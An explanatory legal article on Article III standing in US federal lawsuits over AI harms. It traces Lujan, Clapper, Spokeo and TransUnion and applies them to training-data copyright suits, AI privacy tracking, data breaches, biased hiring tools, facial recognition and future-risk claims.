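# Article III Standing in US Lawsuits over AI Harms and Risks

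## What a plaintiff must show to sue in federal court

Standing is a plaintiff's right to have a court decide a case. In federal court, the requirement comes from Article III of the Constitution, which gives federal courts power over only "cases" and "controversies." The Supreme Court reads those words as requiring the plaintiff to have a personal stake in the outcome. A judge who finds no standing dismisses the suit without deciding whether the defendant broke the law. Article III does not bind state courts.

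Lawsuits over artificial intelligence raise this requirement in very different ways. A person might sue because a chatbot's advice cost them money, because a company trained a model on their data, because an algorithm rejected their job application, or because they fear what a more powerful system will do in ten years. Federal courts apply the same test to all of these plaintiffs, and they developed it in cases about endangered species, wiretaps and credit reports.

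### The three elements

The standard statement of the test comes from the Supreme Court's *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). A plaintiff must show:

- an injury in fact, meaning a harm that is concrete (real and not abstract), particularized (it affects the plaintiff in a personal and individual way) and either actual or imminent;
- traceability, meaning that the injury can fairly be attributed to the defendant's conduct and does not come from the independent action of someone outside the case;
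- redressability, meaning that a ruling for the plaintiff would probably remedy the injury.

The Endangered Species Act requires federal agencies to consult the government's wildlife officials about projects that might jeopardize a protected species. In 1986 the government limited that duty to projects in the United States or on the high seas, and conservation groups sued to restore it for projects in foreign countries. Two of their members swore in affidavits that they had traveled abroad and hoped to return. Joyce Kelly had visited the habitat of the Nile crocodile in Egypt and intended to go again. Amy Skilbred had been to Sri Lanka in 1981 and hoped to go back to see elephants and leopards. Asked at a deposition when she would go, Skilbred said that there was a civil war and that she did not know, but that it would not be the next year.

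The Supreme Court accepted that wanting to watch an animal is an interest a person can sue over. But a plan to go back "some day", with no date or arrangements, did not make the loss imminent. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who joined that part of the opinion, admitted that asking the two women for airline tickets may seem trivial, but he still thought the groups had shown too little. Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote the opinion, also found a redressability problem, but only three other justices joined him on that point. A court could order the Secretary of the Interior to change the rule, but the agencies paying for the projects were not parties to the suit and might ignore the new rule. One of them supplied less than 10 percent of the money for the Sri Lankan project, which might well have gone ahead without that money.

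The passage of *Lujan* that matters most for AI policy is probably its distinction between plaintiffs the government regulates and plaintiffs who want it to regulate someone else more strictly. If the plaintiff is the target of the government's action, such as an AI developer fighting a government order, there is ordinarily little doubt about standing. Standing is much harder to establish for a citizen who sues an agency for failing to restrain an AI developer, because causation and remedy both depend on how the developer would respond to regulation.

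### The burden of proof

The plaintiff has the burden of establishing all three elements, and that burden gets heavier as the case goes on. In a complaint, general allegations of injury may be enough, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss the case presumes that specific facts lie behind them. At summary judgment, when the judge decides whether a trial is needed, the plaintiff must offer affidavits or other evidence of specific facts. The plaintiffs in *Lujan* lost at this stage. At trial, the evidence must support any of those facts that the defendant disputes. A plaintiff can therefore survive a motion to dismiss and still lose on standing years later.

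In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court restated the rule that plaintiffs need standing for each claim they press and each remedy they seek. Someone who lost money to a faulty automated system can seek damages for that loss, but can get an order making the company fix the system only by showing a sufficient risk of future harm. In a class action, every member needs standing to collect individual damages.

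### When the harm has not happened yet

Much of the worry about AI concerns events that have not happened, and the leading case on that kind of injury is about surveillance. In 2008 Congress made it easier for US intelligence agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad, under a provision known as section 702. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who spoke with likely targets overseas sued to strike down the law on the day it took effect. An appeals court let them proceed because it found an "objectively reasonable likelihood" that the government would intercept their calls and emails at some point.

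Five justices to four, the Supreme Court's *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013) reversed that ruling. A threatened injury, Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the majority, must be "certainly impending". The plaintiffs would suffer theirs only if five things all happened:

1. The government decided to target the plaintiffs' foreign contacts.
2. It used section 702 to do so, and not one of its other surveillance powers.
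3. The special court that oversees such surveillance approved the procedures.
4. The government succeeded in intercepting the contacts' communications.
5. The plaintiffs were party to the particular communications it picked up.

The majority did not assign probabilities to these steps, but a long chain of likely steps can be unlikely as a whole. If each step had an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all five would be about 33 percent. The plaintiffs also lacked evidence. They did not know whom the government was targeting, and their affidavits mostly described what they felt they had to assume. Two of the steps depended on decisions by independent officials and judges, which the majority was unwilling to predict. The second step also weakened traceability, because even if interception were certain, the government might have used another power that nobody in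 the case was challenging.

In a footnote, the Supreme Court loosened the test a little. It said that its earlier cases had not always required literal certainty, and that some had found standing based on a "substantial risk" of harm. The footnote leaves open whether "substantial risk" is a different standard from the one in the main text, since these plaintiffs failed under either, though in ordinary English a substantial risk is far short of a certainty. Anyone suing over a future AI harm will want the court to apply the "substantial risk" standard, and will still need concrete facts showing that the defendant's conduct created the risk.

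As a fallback, the plaintiffs argued that they were already being harmed because they were spending money and effort to avoid surveillance, by staying off the phone or traveling to meet people in person. The majority answered that people cannot "manufacture standing" by harming themselves over a danger that is not certainly impending. Otherwise, anyone could qualify for an easier test by spending money on precautions. The plaintiffs also had similar reasons for caution before the 2008 law existed.

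Precautions are still relevant, because the Court recognized in the same footnote that a substantial risk may lead people to reasonably spend money to avoid it. Roughly, the spending counts toward standing when the risk itself would count. A person who pays for monitoring or moves house out of fear of a future AI system does not gain standing from the expense alone. Plaintiffs also cannot establish standing by arguing that nobody could sue if they can't. The majority in *Clapper* rejected that argument.

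### When a company breaks a statute

Congress can place a duty on companies and give private people a right to sue over violations. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 does this for firms that compile reports on consumers. A firm that willfully violates it owes the consumer either actual damages or a sum between $100 and $1,000, and possibly punitive damages. But a violation of a consumer's rights under the Act does not automatically count as an injury that allows the consumer to sue in federal court.

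Spokeo ran a "people search engine", a website that assembles profiles of individuals. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's summary, *Supreme Court Decides Spokeo, Inc. v. Robins* (2016), a man named Robins alleged that his profile described him as married with children, in his fifties, employed, fairly affluent and holding a graduate degree. None of this was true. Robins said that the errors hurt his chances of finding work, even though they look flattering.

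In *Spokeo Inc v Robins* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a bare procedural violation of the Fair Credit Reporting Act could not satisfy Article III. The appeals court had asked whether the violation affected Robins personally, which goes to particularization, but had not properly asked whether it did him any real harm. For example, a consumer reporting agency could break the rules and publish a wrong zip code, and it is hard to see how that would harm anyone. The justices did not decide whether Robins had adequately alleged a real harm, and sent the case back to the appeals court.

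In August 2017 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Robins, holding that his complaint did allege a concrete injury. The law firm MMWR (2017) reported that the court relied on the violation together with the kind of facts Spokeo had got wrong (age, marital status, wealth, education and profession), rather than on any detailed account of lost jobs. Robins was still at the complaint stage, where a plaintiff's burden is lightest.

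### TransUnion: the same error, two results

The credit bureau TransUnion sold businesses an add-on that checked a customer's name against a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The software compared only first and last names, and if they matched, the credit report carried an alert. In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car at a Nissan dealership in California. The salesman refused to sell him one because his name was on a "terrorist list", so his wife bought the car instead.

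Ramirez sued for himself and for 8,184 other people with the same alert in their files. He claimed that TransUnion had not used reasonable procedures to keep the files accurate. His other two claims were that, when people asked for their files, TransUnion sent a first mailing that left out the alert and a second that mentioned it but omitted a required summary of the consumer's rights. A jury found for the class on all three claims and awarded each member $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, more than $60 million in all. The Ninth Circuit cut the total to about $40 million.

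Before trial, the two sides had agreed on a fact that decided much of the appeal. During the seven months the class covered, TransUnion had sent reports on only 1,853 members, Ramirez included, to potential creditors. The alerts on the other 6,332 stayed in its files. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court sorted the class like this:

| Class members | Claim over the alerts | Two claims over the mailings |
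|---|---|---|
| Ramirez | Standing | Standing |
| 1,852 others whose reports reached businesses | Standing | No standing |
| 6,332 whose alerts stayed in the file | No standing | No standing |

Physical and monetary injuries readily qualify as concrete. An intangible harm generally must have a historical analogue, meaning a traditional legal wrong that it closely resembles. For a false accusation of terrorism, the analogue is defamation. TransUnion objected that its alerts were literally true because they only called people a "potential match". Kavanaugh answered that the resemblance need not be exact, and that being labeled a potential terrorist causes much the same harm as being labeled a terrorist.

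But defamation requires publication, which means that someone has to communicate the statement to a third party. Kavanaugh compared the 6,332 undisclosed alerts to an insulting letter that its writer leaves in a desk drawer. The mailing claims failed for everyone except Ramirez because there was no evidence that any other class member had opened the envelopes.

The 6,332 also argued that they had lived with a risk of harm, since TransUnion might have sent out their reports at any moment. *Spokeo* had said that a risk of real harm can sometimes be concrete. The Supreme Court confined that idea to suits for an injunction, which aim to prevent harm. By the time plaintiffs sue for damages, the harm has usually either happened, in which case they can sue over the harm itself, or not happened, which leaves nothing to compensate. Kavanaugh's example is a woman driving home just ahead of a reckless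 driver. She can sue if he hits her, but she can't recover damages for the risk if she gets home safely.

There may be an exception when living under the risk causes a separate injury, such as emotional harm. The class had no evidence of that either, and no evidence that the 6,332 had known about the alerts. The majority observed that many of them would have first learned of their "injury" when they received compensation.

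The plaintiffs' best argument was that the agreed figure covered only seven months, while their claim for damages covered 46. People usually ask for their credit file when they are about to borrow, so TransUnion had probably sent out many of these reports in the other months. The majority called this a serious argument but rejected it for lack of proof, noting that the plaintiffs' lawyers could have tried to contact class members to find out. The inference might have been enough in a complaint, but the burden on plaintiffs rises as a case proceeds, and the inference was too weak after a trial.

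### The case for the limit

A jury found that TransUnion willfully violated the Act toward the whole class, but 6,332 class members could collect nothing for it in federal court. The majority defended this result by appealing to who gets to enforce the law. In its view, Congress writes the statutes, and the President's administration enforces them and decides which violations to pursue and how hard. Voters can hold both accountable for their choices, but private plaintiffs and their lawyers are not accountable to voters and have no duty to consider the public interest. If unharmed people could sue, judges would end up supervising the administration's enforcement choices at the request of whoever filed.

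Kavanaugh illustrates the point with a factory in Maine that illegally pollutes a neighbor's land. The neighbor can sue, but a resident of Hawaii cannot, even if Congress passes a statute authorizing the suit, because winning would bring the resident only the satisfaction of seeing the law obeyed and some money. Without that limit, he argues, Congress could let almost anyone sue almost any violator of almost any federal law. In *Lujan*, Scalia had made the same argument about suits against the government, which he said would transfer to the courts the President's duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed.

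This position is reasonable when applied to AI. Millions of people have a stake in how much risk the public should accept from a new model and how much delay it should accept for more safety, but only two parties would be in the courtroom. An actual injury gives the judge something narrower to decide. Congress and the agencies can act on a danger long before it hurts anyone. The argument is weaker where Congress has itself given people the right to sue, and the four dissenters in *TransUnion* attacked it on that ground.

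The limit hardly affects the more ordinary kind of AI lawsuit. Suppose an investor authorizes an AI trading agent to spend up to $1,000, and a software fault leads it to buy $40,000 of stock, which drops by $9,000 before the investor can sell. The loss is monetary, it is the investor's own and it has already happened. The company's software placed the order, and a payment of $9,000 would compensate for the loss. The investor may still lose the case, perhaps because of the terms of service, but not for lack of standing. If a faulty AI system had killed someone, the injury would be just as clear. Another customer, whose agent has the same fault but has never made a bad trade, is in the same position as the woman who got home safely. That customer cannot sue for damages, and can sue for an order to fix the software only if the danger is imminent and substantial enough.

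## Pleading a harm from data use or an algorithmic decision

An investor who loses $9,000 to a faulty trading agent can name the lost money as the injury. People whose articles or emails went into an AI system, or whose applications an algorithm rejected, usually find it harder to say what they lost. Standing in these cases depends heavily on how the complaint describes the harm, and judges have reached different conclusions on similar facts.

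### Training data and copyright

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 forbids removing a work's "copyright management information", such as its title, author and copyright notice, when the remover has reason to know that this will enable or conceal infringement. The provision appeals to online publishers because, unlike an ordinary infringement suit, it does not require them to register each article with the Copyright Office first. They can also recover $2,500 to $25,000 per violation without proving a loss.

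In February 2024, the publishers Raw Story and AlterNet together sued OpenAI under this provision in the federal trial court in Manhattan. The Intercept filed a separate suit there the same month, and the two cases went to different judges. All three publishers said that OpenAI had stripped the information from thousands of their articles while preparing text to train ChatGPT.

Raw Story lost first, when McMahon (2024), in *Raw Story Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc*, rejected the publishers' comparison of their injury to interference with property. Judge Colleen McMahon pointed out that this part of the DMCA does not give owners control over copying, because OpenAI could reproduce a whole article without violating it as long as the byline and notices stayed on. She knew of no traditional wrong of removing a byline from a copy nobody else sees, and the publishers had not alleged that ChatGPT had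 ever shown anyone an article with its byline or notices removed. Their articles were in much the same position as the terrorist alerts that TransUnion never sent out.

The publishers also wanted an order removing the articles from the training sets. OpenAI conceded that reproducing an article without credit would have historical analogues, so the dispute was over how likely ChatGPT was to do it. McMahon thought the likelihood was "remote", given how much other text ChatGPT had learned from. The publishers' statistics about plagiarism by an earlier version did not persuade her that the current one posed a substantial risk. She thought the publishers were really complaining that OpenAI had used their work without paying, which is not the harm this provision addresses.

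In the other case, Judge Jed Rakoff accepted the property analogue in a February 2025 opinion, which FindLaw reproduces as *The Intercept Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc*. He reasoned that copyright suits are older than the Constitution, that Congress has expanded authors' rights many times since 1790, and that the DMCA added one more. In his view, publication mattered in *TransUnion* only because the analogue there was defamation, and an injury to property doesn't require publication. OpenAI and its co-defendant Microsoft made the good argument that a missing byline is a failure to give credit, and that American law traditionally gave authors no right to credit. Rakoff answered that one close analogue is enough, even if a less helpful one also fits. He did not mention McMahon's contrary ruling, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Rakoff's long-awaited decision allowing DMCA 1202(b)(1) claim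 to proceed* (2025) noted.

On December 4, 2026, the Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, vacated McMahon's ruling and ordered the trial court to let the publishers amend their complaint. Raw Story (2026), which was on the winning side, reports that the judges agreed that text extraction, the process OpenAI allegedly used to remove the information, itself involved unauthorized copying. Copying is the oldest injury in copyright law. The publishers had already moved to this theory after losing before McMahon, describing the process as infringement in its own right in a January 2025 brief available from Law360 (2025).

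The vote was 2–1, and *US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) gives some of the reasoning. Judge Richard Wesley's majority opinion is narrower than Rakoff's because it left open whether stripping the information is an injury by itself. Judge Dennis Jacobs objected in dissent that the publishers would have suffered the same harm if the bylines had stayed on. That objection has some force, because the DMCA provision forbids the stripping and not the copying. But the publishers allege that OpenAI did both in a single step, and a plaintiff probably doesn't have to separate them at the complaint stage. A similar complaint would be safer if it described how the developer made its copies.

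Some publishers rely on a different part of the DMCA, which forbids bypassing a login, paywall or other technological barrier that controls access to a work. Vandevelde, Samplin and Leopold (April 2026), three defense lawyers at Gibson Dunn, argue in *The Article III Standing Problem for AI-Scraping Anti-Circumvention Claims* that many of these claims also fail for lack of standing. They start from a 2010 decision in which the Ninth Circuit held that a plaintiff can sue over a bypassed barrier even if no infringement followed. The court also observed that copyright owners historically had no right to prevent mere access. The lawyers conclude that if access is the only harm, the harm has no traditional analogue.

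Their main example of a court reasoning this way was McMahon's order, which the Second Circuit has since vacated. A bot that gets past a paywall to collect training text normally also saves what it finds, so the plaintiff can plead copying, as Raw Story did. The argument is stronger against a platform that sues over scraped posts whose copyright belongs to its users. These claims can also fail on the merits. In December 2025 another Manhattan judge dismissed such a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis because instructions telling bots not to scrape a site are not a technological barrier, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Wins Partial Dismissal of Ziff Davis' Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reported.

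### What a tool could do and what it did

Google originally made its Gemini AI features in Gmail, Chat and Meet opt-in, but later turned them on by default. In *Thele v. Google*, users claimed that Gemini was tracking their private communications and "could have" picked up financial, medical or employment details. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in July 2026. According to a summary of the ruling by Vivian Wen, a lawyer at a firm that defends technology companies, the users had not identified what personal data, if any, Gemini accessed or used. They also could not get an injunction, because they could end the risk by turning the feature off. That reasoning will be hard for plaintiffs to overcome when they sue over a default setting, since they will already know enough to change it.

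MLex's *Claims against Google over Gemini AI privacy dismissed by US judge* (2026) reported that the judge gave the users leave to amend. A better complaint might attach Gemini's summary of an email one plaintiff received from a doctor.

An earlier case against Google, *Ambriz v. Google* (February 2025), seems to point the other way. Callers alleged that Google's AI tools had transcribed their phone calls in violation of the California Invasion of Privacy Act. The judge held that Google's capability to train its models on the calls was enough, whether or not it had done so. Six months later, the Ninth Circuit required actual harm in *Popa v. Microsoft*. Aiello, in *The Collapse of Capability Theory*, calls the two approaches incompatible and expects the Ninth Circuit to have to choose between them.

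The conflict is less direct than that, because *Ambriz* decided whether the callers had stated a claim under a California statute, while *Popa* decided whether a plaintiff had standing. A legislature can write a statute that a company violates merely by having a capability, even if no one suffers an injury that Article III recognizes. The callers in *Ambriz* also alleged that Google's software had actually transcribed their conversations, which looks much more like traditional eavesdropping than anything in *Thele*. Aiello is right, though, that a plaintiff who alleges only a capability will have trouble establishing standing in federal court. Judges must check standing even if the company doesn't raise it. Microsoft never argued standing in its own motion to dismiss Ashley Popa's case, and the trial judge dismissed her claims against it anyway.

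In *Popa v. Microsoft Corporation*, Popa sued under Pennsylvania's wiretapping law after browsing a pet-supply website that used Microsoft's Clarity software. Clarity records clicks, mouse movements and typing so that a business can replay a customer's visit. Judge Rakoff, who had found standing for The Intercept, wrote the opinion as a visiting judge on the Ninth Circuit. Rakoff (2025) compared the software to a store clerk who watches which aisles are popular. At most, it had collected Popa's preferences in pet products and her street name.

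Popa's lawyers argued that any violation of a privacy statute is an injury, since the common law had long protected privacy. Rakoff replied that the common law had never recognized a "free-roaming privacy right". It recognized four wrongs: intruding on someone's seclusion, publicizing their private life, using their name or likeness, and placing them in a false light. A plaintiff must show a harm similar to one of these. Popa relied on the first two, which require an intrusion or disclosure that would be highly offensive to a reasonable person. Tracking that captured medical or financial information might qualify. Eric Goldman, in *Ninth Circuit Dismisses "Session Replay" Lawsuit*, adds that collection followed by something like identity theft might be enough, but that plaintiffs rarely have evidence of this when they file.

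Courts elsewhere have allowed similar claims. In *D'Antonio v. Cable News Network*, a visitor to CNN's website complained that trackers had collected his IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) and details of his device. In 2026, a Manhattan federal judge acknowledged that courts were divided, found no fact that settled which line of cases to follow, and let the suit proceed because it was at an early stage. Neves (2026), in *Website Tracking Claims Find Very Low Threshold For Article III Standing*, thinks the suit survived because of the allegations about data brokers. The plaintiff alleged that the brokers behind the trackers could match an IP address to a named person, pooled their data, and sold the resulting profiles to advertisers.

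But a New York federal judge dismissed a suit against the operators of an AI-powered marketing platform, according to the legal news service Mealey's in *Web Users Ask Judge To Reconsider Dismissal Of Class Action Suit* (August 2026). The plaintiffs said the operators had collected and made money from their email addresses and their device and browser information. An email address usually identifies a person more directly than an IP address does, so the kind of data does not explain the two results. Plaintiffs have a better chance if they describe what happened to the data after collection, but which judge hears the case may matter as much.

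### Stolen data and leaked data

Federal appeals courts have disagreed for more than a decade about whether a data breach injures people before a thief uses their information. In 2015 the Seventh Circuit let customers of the department store Neiman Marcus sue, reasoning that hackers steal card numbers to use them. Two years later the Fourth Circuit turned away veterans whose records were on a laptop stolen from a hospital, because nobody had shown that the thief wanted the records or had looked at them.

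*TransUnion* then ruled out damages for a bare risk, and courts have since disagreed about what more a plaintiff must show. In 2023 the Second Circuit held that exposing a Social Security number to a hacker was by itself close enough to the traditional wrong of publicizing private facts to support standing. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Georgia, Florida and Alabama, looks for misuse of the data, though it counts offering stolen card numbers for sale on a criminal website as misuse.

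Two dismissals in 2026 show how much detail the stricter courts expect. A breach at Bitcoin Depot, which runs cryptocurrency ATMs, exposed data on about 26,000 people. One of them, Quincey Hall, sued in Georgia and pleaded a significant risk of identity theft. Maatman, Bjork and Garippo explain in *Georgia Federal Court Holds That To Establish Article III Standing To Sue* that he lost because he had not alleged that his own data had been misused or had reached a known criminal site.

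The other case followed a July 2025 cyberattack on Healthcare Interactive, a health technology company. According to Mealey's *Data Breach Claims Dismissed For Failure To Show Injury, Traceability* (2026), six of the 17 named plaintiffs described more specific harms, but a Maryland judge found that none had tied those harms closely enough to the breach or to information the company held. A victim of fraud needs to say which piece of data the thief used and that the defendant had it. Both judges left the plaintiffs free to try again.

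Standing is harder to show for personal data inside an AI model than in either of these cases. Suppose a developer scrapes someone's medical record from a badly secured website and trains a model on it. Even the courts most sympathetic to breach victims rely on the thief's motive, and here there is no thief, only a developer who wanted text and had no interest in the person's credit. While the record stays in the training set, it resembles the unsent letter in the desk drawer.

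The plaintiff has a stronger case for standing if the model reveals their record to another user, because they can then compare the harm to the publicizing of private facts. How much this helps depends on the circuit. As Rakoff described the disagreement in *Popa*, the Eleventh Circuit checks each element of the traditional wrong, including publicity, so disclosure to one user may not be enough. The Third Circuit, which includes Pennsylvania and New Jersey, asks only whether the harm is of the same kind, but has also said that a disclosure that stays nonpublic is unlikely to cause the same humiliation. A plaintiff who gets the model to reproduce their own record has shown that the model can reveal it. That could support an injunction if strangers are likely to do the same, but a claim for damages would have the same weakness as the complaint in *Thele*.

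### Biased screening tools

People rejected by a biased tool for a job or an apartment have the most straightforward standing. They may not need to prove that a fair tool would have accepted them. In a 1993 case about city contracts reserved for minority-owned businesses, the Supreme Court held that a bidder's injury was being unable to compete on an equal footing. Someone who never applied and has no plans to usually has only a generalized grievance, an abstract complaint shared with the public at large.

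Tracing the rejection to the tool is harder, because applicants seldom see the software or learn their score. *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in a California federal court, shows what an applicant can plead without that information. Workday sells hiring software to employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, alleged that he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using it and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin found it plausible that software rather than a person had made such decisions, and let his main discrimination claims proceed. She was deciding whether he had stated a claim, not whether he had standing, but the same facts would help show traceability, which does not require proof that the tool was the only cause.

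Workday argued that its customers make the hiring decisions, which would mean that someone outside the case might have caused the injury. Lin accepted Mobley's allegation that the employers had delegated rejecting candidates to the software. The causal link is weaker when a recruiter reads a score and then decides, but the Supreme Court has accepted injuries that pass through other people's choices when those choices are a predictable response to the defendant's conduct. The Intercept faced a similar problem because OpenAI kept its recent training sets secret. The Intercept's data scientist searched public recreations of older sets and found 5,026 of the publication's web addresses in one and 2,753 in another. Rakoff let The Intercept plead the rest on "information and belief" because OpenAI held the facts.

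Civil rights groups have long used testers, people who pose as applicants to detect discrimination. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), a landlord's staff told a Black tester that no apartments were available and told a white tester that some were. Neither wanted to move in. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the Black tester could sue, because the Fair Housing Act gives everyone a right to truthful information about available housing. The white tester, who had been told the truth, had no such claim.

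Testing works well on algorithms because a tester can submit pairs of applications that differ only in a name. But the injury in *Havens* was being lied to about whether housing was available. A tester has the same injury if an automated message falsely says an apartment is gone, but probably not if an invented application gets a low score that only the landlord sees. The Supreme Court dismissed a case about disability-law testers as moot in 2023, so *Havens* remains good law, but it predates *TransUnion* and it is unclear how far the current justices would extend it.

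*Havens* also let a fair-housing group sue in its own right, because the landlord's false information had hampered its housing counseling and drained its resources. For decades, advocacy groups relied on this ruling to argue that spending money to fight a practice was an injury. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), in which medical groups opposed to abortion challenged the government's loosening of the rules for the drug mifepristone. The groups had paid for studies and petitions against it. The Court held unanimously that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing", and called *Havens* an unusual case in which the defendant had directly interfered with the group's core activities.

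Under that rule, a nonprofit that audits a hiring algorithm and campaigns against it can't base standing on what it spent doing so, although California's own courts are more generous. A housing counselor has a better argument if clients keep failing a faulty tenant screen and each placement takes longer as a result, but needs records to support it. In August 2026 the Sixth Circuit, which covers Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee, ruled against an advocacy group that Michigan officials had indirectly associated with a list of hate groups. The group had forfeited its argument about diverted resources and in any event offered no "concrete details", according to the State Bar of Michigan's *American Freedom Law Ctr. v. Nessel* (2026). An organization can avoid the problem by suing on behalf of a member whom the tool rejected.

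### Small harms and large awards

In *Privacy Harms* (2022), the privacy scholars Daniel Solove and Danielle Citron argue that courts have misunderstood this kind of injury. They say a privacy violation often causes each person only some anxiety or inconvenience, and that judges dismiss these effects one by one even when the total across millions of people is large. If a company's default setting does a dollar's worth of harm to each of 50 million users, the total is $50 million, but no single user has a reason to sue. Statutory damages and class actions exist partly to solve that problem.

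Solove and Citron's *Standing and Privacy Harms* (2021), a response to *TransUnion*, criticizes the historical test itself. They note that the injury-in-fact requirement dates only from the 1970s, and that the first federal copyright law let owners collect damages without proving a financial loss. The privacy wrongs that judges now treat as traditional grew out of an 1890 law review article, and courts took decades to adopt them. They argue that if "traditional" can include these wrongs, the test gives judges little guidance about how close an analogue has to be. The opposite rulings for Raw Story and The Intercept, on nearly the same facts, support this argument.

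Businesses reply that without the test, people who have lost nothing could collect large sums. In a press release on Mondaq, Wiley, the law firm that represented business groups in *Popa*, complains of "harm-free litigation" over commonplace internet technology. Under the jury's original award in *TransUnion*, the 6,332 people whose alerts never left the company's files would have received about $46 million in total. A company facing that much liability may settle a weak case, and its other customers may end up paying.

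That is a good argument for Congress to lower the awards, but it doesn't explain why someone with a real but minor injury should get nothing. But adding up small harms only helps if each person has suffered one. Solove and Citron say that an error in a credit file can discourage people from applying for loans or jobs. That is plausible for people who know about the error, but the 6,332 class members had no evidence that they knew. Popa could not name anything embarrassing or private that Microsoft had collected. A million users in her position would have a larger claim for statutory damages without any more evidence of harm.

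## Asking a court to stop a future harm, up to catastrophe

*TransUnion* ruled out damages for a bare risk of harm but still allows injunctions, which are usually what people worried about future harm from AI want. They must show that the harm is imminent, and even those who have already suffered it once may be unable to do so.

### One injury does not prove the next

In October 1976, Los Angeles police officers stopped Adolph Lyons over a burned-out taillight. By his account, he did not resist, and an officer put him in a chokehold that knocked him unconscious and damaged his larynx. He sued for damages and for an order forbidding chokeholds unless a suspect threatened deadly force. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that he had no standing to seek the order. He needed to show that the police would probably stop him again and that an officer would again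 choke him without provocation. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote in dissent that nobody could challenge the practice under this rule because nobody can know they will be the next victim, even though 16 people had died after Los Angeles officers used the hold on them.

A person misidentified by facial recognition is in much the same position. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams because software had wrongly matched his old driver's license photo to a shoplifter on store video. He could seek damages for the arrest, but to get an order changing how the police used the software, he would have needed to show that they would search for another suspect's face, that the software would wrongly match him again, and that detectives would again arrest him without properly checking the match.

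Unlike Lyons, Williams could argue that software behaves more consistently than a police officer. If an expert could show that his photo came up unusually often in searches, a second false match would be much less speculative. Detroit settled his suit in 2024 and agreed to stop arresting people based on a facial recognition match alone. A shopper would have an easier case if a supermarket's cameras mistook her for a banned thief every Saturday, because she could show a pattern and would soon need to buy groceries again.

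### Self-censorship as a present injury

Some plaintiffs can avoid predicting future harm because the threat of it has already changed what they do. In October 2025, three labor unions representing auto workers, communications workers and teachers sued the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security. Their *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the government uses AI and other automated tools to search the posts of noncitizens living lawfully in the United States for views it dislikes, and tries to silence these noncitizens by threatening immigration enforcement.

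*Clapper* is an obstacle for the unions, because the lawyers and journalists in that case had also changed their behavior out of fear of surveillance. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), a case about Army monitoring of protesters, the Supreme Court held that a merely subjective "chill" on speech is not an injury. The U.S. government (2026) argued that the unions had no standing, either on behalf of their members or in their own right.

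A Supreme Court ruling about a subpoena helped the unions. In 2023 New Jersey's attorney general subpoenaed donor information from First Choice, a religious nonprofit, and warned that it could face penalties for refusing. The lower federal courts found no injury because no judge had yet ordered First Choice to comply. On April 29, 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026), the justices reasoned that such a demand starts discouraging people from associating with a group as soon as an official makes it, and continues to do so for as long as it is outstanding. The unions sent the ruling to their judge on May 4.

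On October 1, 2026, Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to dismiss the unions' case. He concluded that the unions have standing both for themselves and for their members, according to the docket kept by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. *A Victory for Freedom of Speech Online* (2026), a newsletter from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which represents the unions, quotes him as finding it "objectively reasonable" for noncitizens to hold back given a "credible threat" of immigration action. The unions describe a public campaign to intimidate people, unlike the *Clapper* plaintiffs, who were guessing about a secret program.

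In *Clapper*, the Court doubted that the government would ever single out the plaintiffs' contacts, and AI weakens that doubt too. If software scans everybody's posts, a noncitizen who criticizes the administration online has much more reason to expect the government to notice.

Hellerstein's ruling does not stop the monitoring, and the unions will need evidence later. They have a survey, which EFF described when they sued. Among respondents who knew of the program, over 60 percent of the auto workers and over 30 percent of the communications workers had changed what they did on social media. The government will probably object that frightened members were more likely to respond. Redressability could also be a problem. In June 2025 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against two documentary film groups that had challenged a rule making visa applicants disclose their social media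 history. Bloomberg Law's *DC Circuit Nixes Suit Over Social Media Review for Visa Seekers* (2025) reported that the groups had not alleged that winning would fix their injuries.

### Small risks spread over many people

Plaintiffs who fear a physical danger usually cannot point to anything like a deleted post. What they have is a probability, and the D.C. Circuit once accepted a very small one. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), an environmental group with nearly half a million members challenged a rule allowing continued use of methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer and so lets through more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The rule's defenders in industry put each person's added lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer at about 1 in 200,000. For the whole membership, that gives:

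500,000 × 1/200,000 = 2.5 expected cases

The chance that at least one member would get cancer because of the rule is 1 − (1 − 1/200,000)^500,000, or about 92 percent. The judges inferred from the statistics that two to four members would develop cancer. They held that the group had standing, but the group lost on the merits.

Earlier that year the same judges had ruled the other way, in an opinion they later withdrew. They had looked at each person's yearly risk of dying, about 1 in 4.2 billion, instead of the lifetime risk of getting cancer, though both risks came from the same rule. Bradley and Young's *Standing and Probabilistic Injury* (2024) identifies this as a general problem with probability thresholds, because the probability depends on how one frames the injury. The two law professors add that Article III supplies no threshold. They would have courts use the underlying law to decide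 which injuries count, and leave most timing questions to ripeness, a separate doctrine about whether a dispute is ready for a judge.

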